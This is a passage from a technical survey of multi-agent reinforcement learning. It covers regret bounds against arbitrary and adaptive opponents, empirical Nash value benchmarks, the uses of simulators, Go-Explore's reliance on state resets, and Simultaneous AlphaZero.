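Tian and colleagues therefore settle for Nash-value regret. They bound it with a variant of V-learning, which does not need to see the opponent's actions. Once K is at least H³SA, the regret is at most about

H² (SA)^(1/3) K^(2/3),

where A counts only the learner's own actions. With several opponents, the learner treats them as one, so the bound does not grow with their number. The benchmark is then what the learner can guarantee if they all conspire against it.

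The proof for V-learning in self-play relies on all players running the same algorithm. With an arbitrary opponent, a state's value estimate averages over the opponent's past policies and can lag behind the current policy. Tian and colleagues discount old visits more strongly, by a factor G, which gives a regret bound of about √(GH⁵SAK) + KH/G. With G = 1, as in self-play, the second term is KH, the largest possible regret. A larger G reduces this term but leaves fewer effective samples, and the best balance gives regret that grows as K^(2/3). In a game with 100 states, ten steps, ten actions and a billion episodes, this balance sets G to 10, which puts about 64% of the weight on the last 1% of visits.

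This bound does not improve when the opponent never changes, although the learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, address this with an intermediate benchmark, the empirical Nash value, which is the value of a game in which the opponent may choose, in each state, only among the policies it used during the K episodes. For a fixed opponent, the regret against this benchmark equals the external regret. In the door game, the benchmark is 0.6 with the helpful partner. If the partner waits in even one episode, the benchmark drops to 0.4, because it is computed against the worst policy the partner has used.

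Leaving out the factors of H, S and A, their regret is at most about

min{ √K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK) }.

L is one more than the number of times the opponent changes policy. C is the total distance, over all steps and episodes, between the opponent's policy and a fixed worst-case mixture of its policies. C is zero for a fixed opponent and at most of order HK. For a million episodes, the bound is of order 1,000 for a fixed opponent, 3,200 for one that changes policy nine times, and 10,000 in the worst case.

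The learner does not need to know C or L. It runs a version of V-learning in epochs and repeatedly computes an upper bound on its regret. If that bound exceeds what an opponent with an unchanging policy could cause, the opponent must have changed policy, and the learner restarts. After a number of restarts, the learner tries a schedule with more frequent updates, which works better against an opponent that changes policy often. The main theorem covers opponents who choose their policies in advance, and an appendix gives similar results for opponents who adapt.

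*Near-Optimal √K-Regret* (November 2026), by the same four authors, shows why this approach gets stuck at K^(2/3). Suppose that reaching a certain state at step 2 gives a loss of 0 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of the loss is still only 0.01 at the end. Over those 10,000 episodes, the estimates the learner passes back to step 1 add up to about 50, while the actual loss is 10,000. Forgetting old episodes faster shortens the lag but makes it harder to distinguish actions of similar value. The paper uses this trade-off to prove a lower bound of order K^(2/3) for epoch-based V-learning with a fixed growth rate, even if the opponent changes policy at most once.

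Their new algorithm avoids the lag by maintaining many complete tables of predicted losses. After each episode, it lowers the weight of tables whose predicted loss at one step was smaller than the observed loss plus their own prediction for the next step. In each state, it mixes the policies attached to the tables so that the predictions stay close to the episode's total loss however the opponent plays. The resulting √K bound holds even if the opponent sees the learner's policy for the episode before choosing its own.

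The algorithm is computationally impractical, since it would need more than 10^7,700 tables for 100 states, ten steps and 10⁸ episodes. Its average shortfall falls to ε after about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, compared with H⁶SA/ε³ in the bound of Tian and colleagues. The new bound is therefore smaller only if ε is below H/S, which is 0.1 in this game.

The table lists the main results. A counts joint actions in the third row and the learner's own actions in the last.

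| Benchmark | What the learner sees of the opponent | Regret over K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy | nothing | at least min{√(2^H K), K} |
| Best fixed Markov policy | actions | at least min{K, 2^H} |
| Best fixed Markov policy | policy, after each episode | at most √(H⁴S²AK) |
| Best policy with memory | policy, after each episode | at least min{K, 2^H} |
| Empirical Nash value | nothing | at most H^(5/2)S√(AK) |

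### Opponents who react

External regret takes the opponent's past behaviour as given, which can be misleading if the opponent reacts to the learner. Suppose the partner in the door game always takes the small sack, and pushes only if player 1 pushed in the previous episode. If player 1 always waits, it has no external regret, because the partner waits too and waiting is the best response to that. But if player 1 always pushed, it would earn 0.6 per episode after the first.

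Policy regret counts this loss by comparing the learner with the best fixed policy under the responses that policy would have provoked. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, gives the examples of self-driving cars among human drivers and trading algorithms. For games where the players see the state only partly, Arora proves policy regret of order √T over T episodes and a lower bound with the same dependence on T. The upper bound assumes that the opponent responds only to the learner's most recent policies, that similar policies provoke similar responses, and that a few steps of observations are enough to distinguish the possible dynamics. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) also finds the problem hard in general and reaches √T policy regret under an assumption about how the opponent responds.

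Human drivers may or may not satisfy such conditions. Traders who are trying to exploit one another have a reason to violate them.

### What a simulator can replace

In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact simulator removes most of these difficulties. The learner can find an ε-Nash equilibrium by self-play in the simulator before it plays the opponent. Its policy from that equilibrium earns at least V\* − 2ε on average, whatever the opponent does, so its Nash-value regret is small from the first real episode. Board games, card games and video games come with exact simulators because the rules, or the program that runs the game, define the transitions.

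Driving, markets and negotiation have no such program, and a simulator of the environment would not supply the other participants' behaviour. In a negotiation, the environment does little more than pass messages, and nearly all the difficulty lies in how people respond to them. Copies of the learner can stand in for the other participants during training, but in general-sum games the copies may settle on a convention that outsiders don't share. In the door game, two players trained in separate runs may each have learned to take the large sack, so neither gets anything from the vault when they play each other.

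Nan Jiang's *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) distinguishes two uses of simulators that researchers often confuse. A "digital twin" copies the real system so closely that a policy trained in it can be deployed directly, as in much of robotics. A "vibe simulator" captures only the essential dynamics. Developers use it to test the whole procedure, from data collection to evaluation, and then train the final policy on data from the real system. Jiang drew the distinction after suggesting a simulator as a rough test bed for a wireless network, to which a collaborator objected that modelling how radio beams reflect would be a huge research project.

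Different sample bounds apply to the two uses. In a digital twin, developers may query any state or reload a saved one, so the rates for a generative model or local access apply, and the samples are simulated transitions. A vibe simulator must impose the same limits as the real system, so the rates for play usually apply, and the samples are real transitions. Jiang considers resets valid in a digital twin but not for methods meant to learn in the real system. Jiang also thinks digital twins are often infeasible for complex physics and human behaviour, although generative models may make them feasible in more cases, for example by imitating users.

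### Returning to saved states in Atari games

The dispute over resets grew out of *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method of the same name for Atari games with rare rewards. The learner keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It picks one, restores the saved emulator state, explores from there with random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. Restoring saved states in this way is a form of local access.

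The action sequences it finds work only if the game repeats itself exactly, so a second phase uses them as demonstrations to train a policy that can handle random disturbances. The later paper by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), *First return, then explore*, reports these average scores:

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
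| Go-Explore with resets | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| The same, with game-specific features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Without resets, with game-specific features | 97,728 | 20,093 |

In the last row, the learner used a trained policy to play its way back to old states instead of resetting to them. That version still beat every earlier algorithm, so part of the gain comes from the archive and the game-specific features rather than from resets. The reset version scored about 18 times higher on one game and five times higher on the other. This comparison does not isolate the effect of resets, because the scores without resets were still rising when training ended and only the reset version had a separate retraining phase.

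In a simulation where a robot arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, a standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore with resets reliably found solutions for all four shelves. A control method that gave bonuses for reaching new states found only a fraction of the situations Go-Explore found, even after 50 times as many frames.

These are all single-agent tasks. Mhammedi and colleagues also count AlphaGo and its successors as using local access, because these programs search ahead from the current position both in training and during play.

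### Planning ahead when both players move at once

AlphaZero, one of those successors, was built for games in which players take turns. Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, adapt it to two-player zero-sum Markov games with simultaneous moves and deterministic transitions. The program uses the known transition function to search a few steps ahead from the current state. At each state in the search tree, both players run regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to the player's regret for not having used it. A neural network estimates the values at the edge of the tree, and the search results then become training targets for the network.

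They tested it in a chase between two vehicles and in a game where one satellite tries to keep another in view. With 50 searches per move, search with learned values beat plain search by 0.60 in the chase and by 1.48 in the satellite game, averaged over both roles. Also starting the search from learned regrets raised the satellite margin to 2.78 but left the chase margin unchanged. These scores come from matches between the programs, so they do not measure how much a best response could gain.

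The theoretical guarantee covers a version that starts its searches from states drawn from a fixed distribution, which requires a simulator that can start from any state. The version in the experiments takes its states from self-play, so it only needs to search ahead from states it has reached. Becker and Sunberg also study errors in what the networks learn. In one test, learned regrets and strategies helped when their errors were at most 0.1 and hurt when they were 0.2. All of these tests assume that the simulator itself is exact.

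### When a simulator is worth building

An inexact simulator adds an error that more samples cannot remove. Suppose that for every joint action, the simulator's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones by at most R in total variation. An error at step h changes a policy's value by at most R(H − h), since at most H − h in reward can follow. Over an episode, this adds up to at most H(H − 1)R/2. An equilibrium gap is the difference between two values, each of which can be off by this amount, so an exact equilibrium of the simulator can have a gap of up to H(H − 1)R in the real game. Keeping this gap below a tenth of the largest possible value requires R of about 1% for ten steps and about 0.1% for 100 steps. Longer horizons therefore require a more accurate simulator in the worst case, though errors in states that matter little do less harm.

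If developers make a simulator accurate by fitting it to data from the real system, they still have to explore that system, and they need as much data as they would to learn a model through play. A simulator reduces the real data they must collect only if it is built using knowledge from other sources, such as the rules of a game, established physics or existing logs.

When such knowledge is available, the main benefit of a simulator in a small game is speed. In the two-player game with 100 states, ten steps, ten actions each and ε = 1, V-learning's rate for play is 10⁹ transitions and Q-FTRL's rate for a generative model is 2 × 10⁷. If each real transition takes a second, learning by play would take about 32 years. A simulator that produces a million transitions per second would need 17 minutes to run V-learning from the start state and 20 seconds to run Q-FTRL. Letting the learner query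 arbitrary states would therefore save only 16 minutes, which is hardly worth extra work. In a finite game, it can never reduce the samples needed for an equilibrium from a fixed start by more than a factor of about H².

In a large game, learning may be feasible only if the simulator can restore earlier states, as the single-agent separations show. Saving and reloading states is usually easy to add to an existing simulator, so it is worth including. Starting from states that no one has reached is harder to support. It matters mainly when the policy must work from such states, or when the real transitions may lead to states that the simulated ones never reach.

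When the learner doesn't control every player, the type of game matters as much as its size. In a two-player zero-sum game, an accurate simulator of the environment is enough to learn a policy that guarantees nearly the value of the game against any opponent. In driving or negotiation, an equilibrium among copies of the learner carries no such guarantee, however accurate the simulator. In these settings, developers also need data on how other people behave, including how they respond to the learner.
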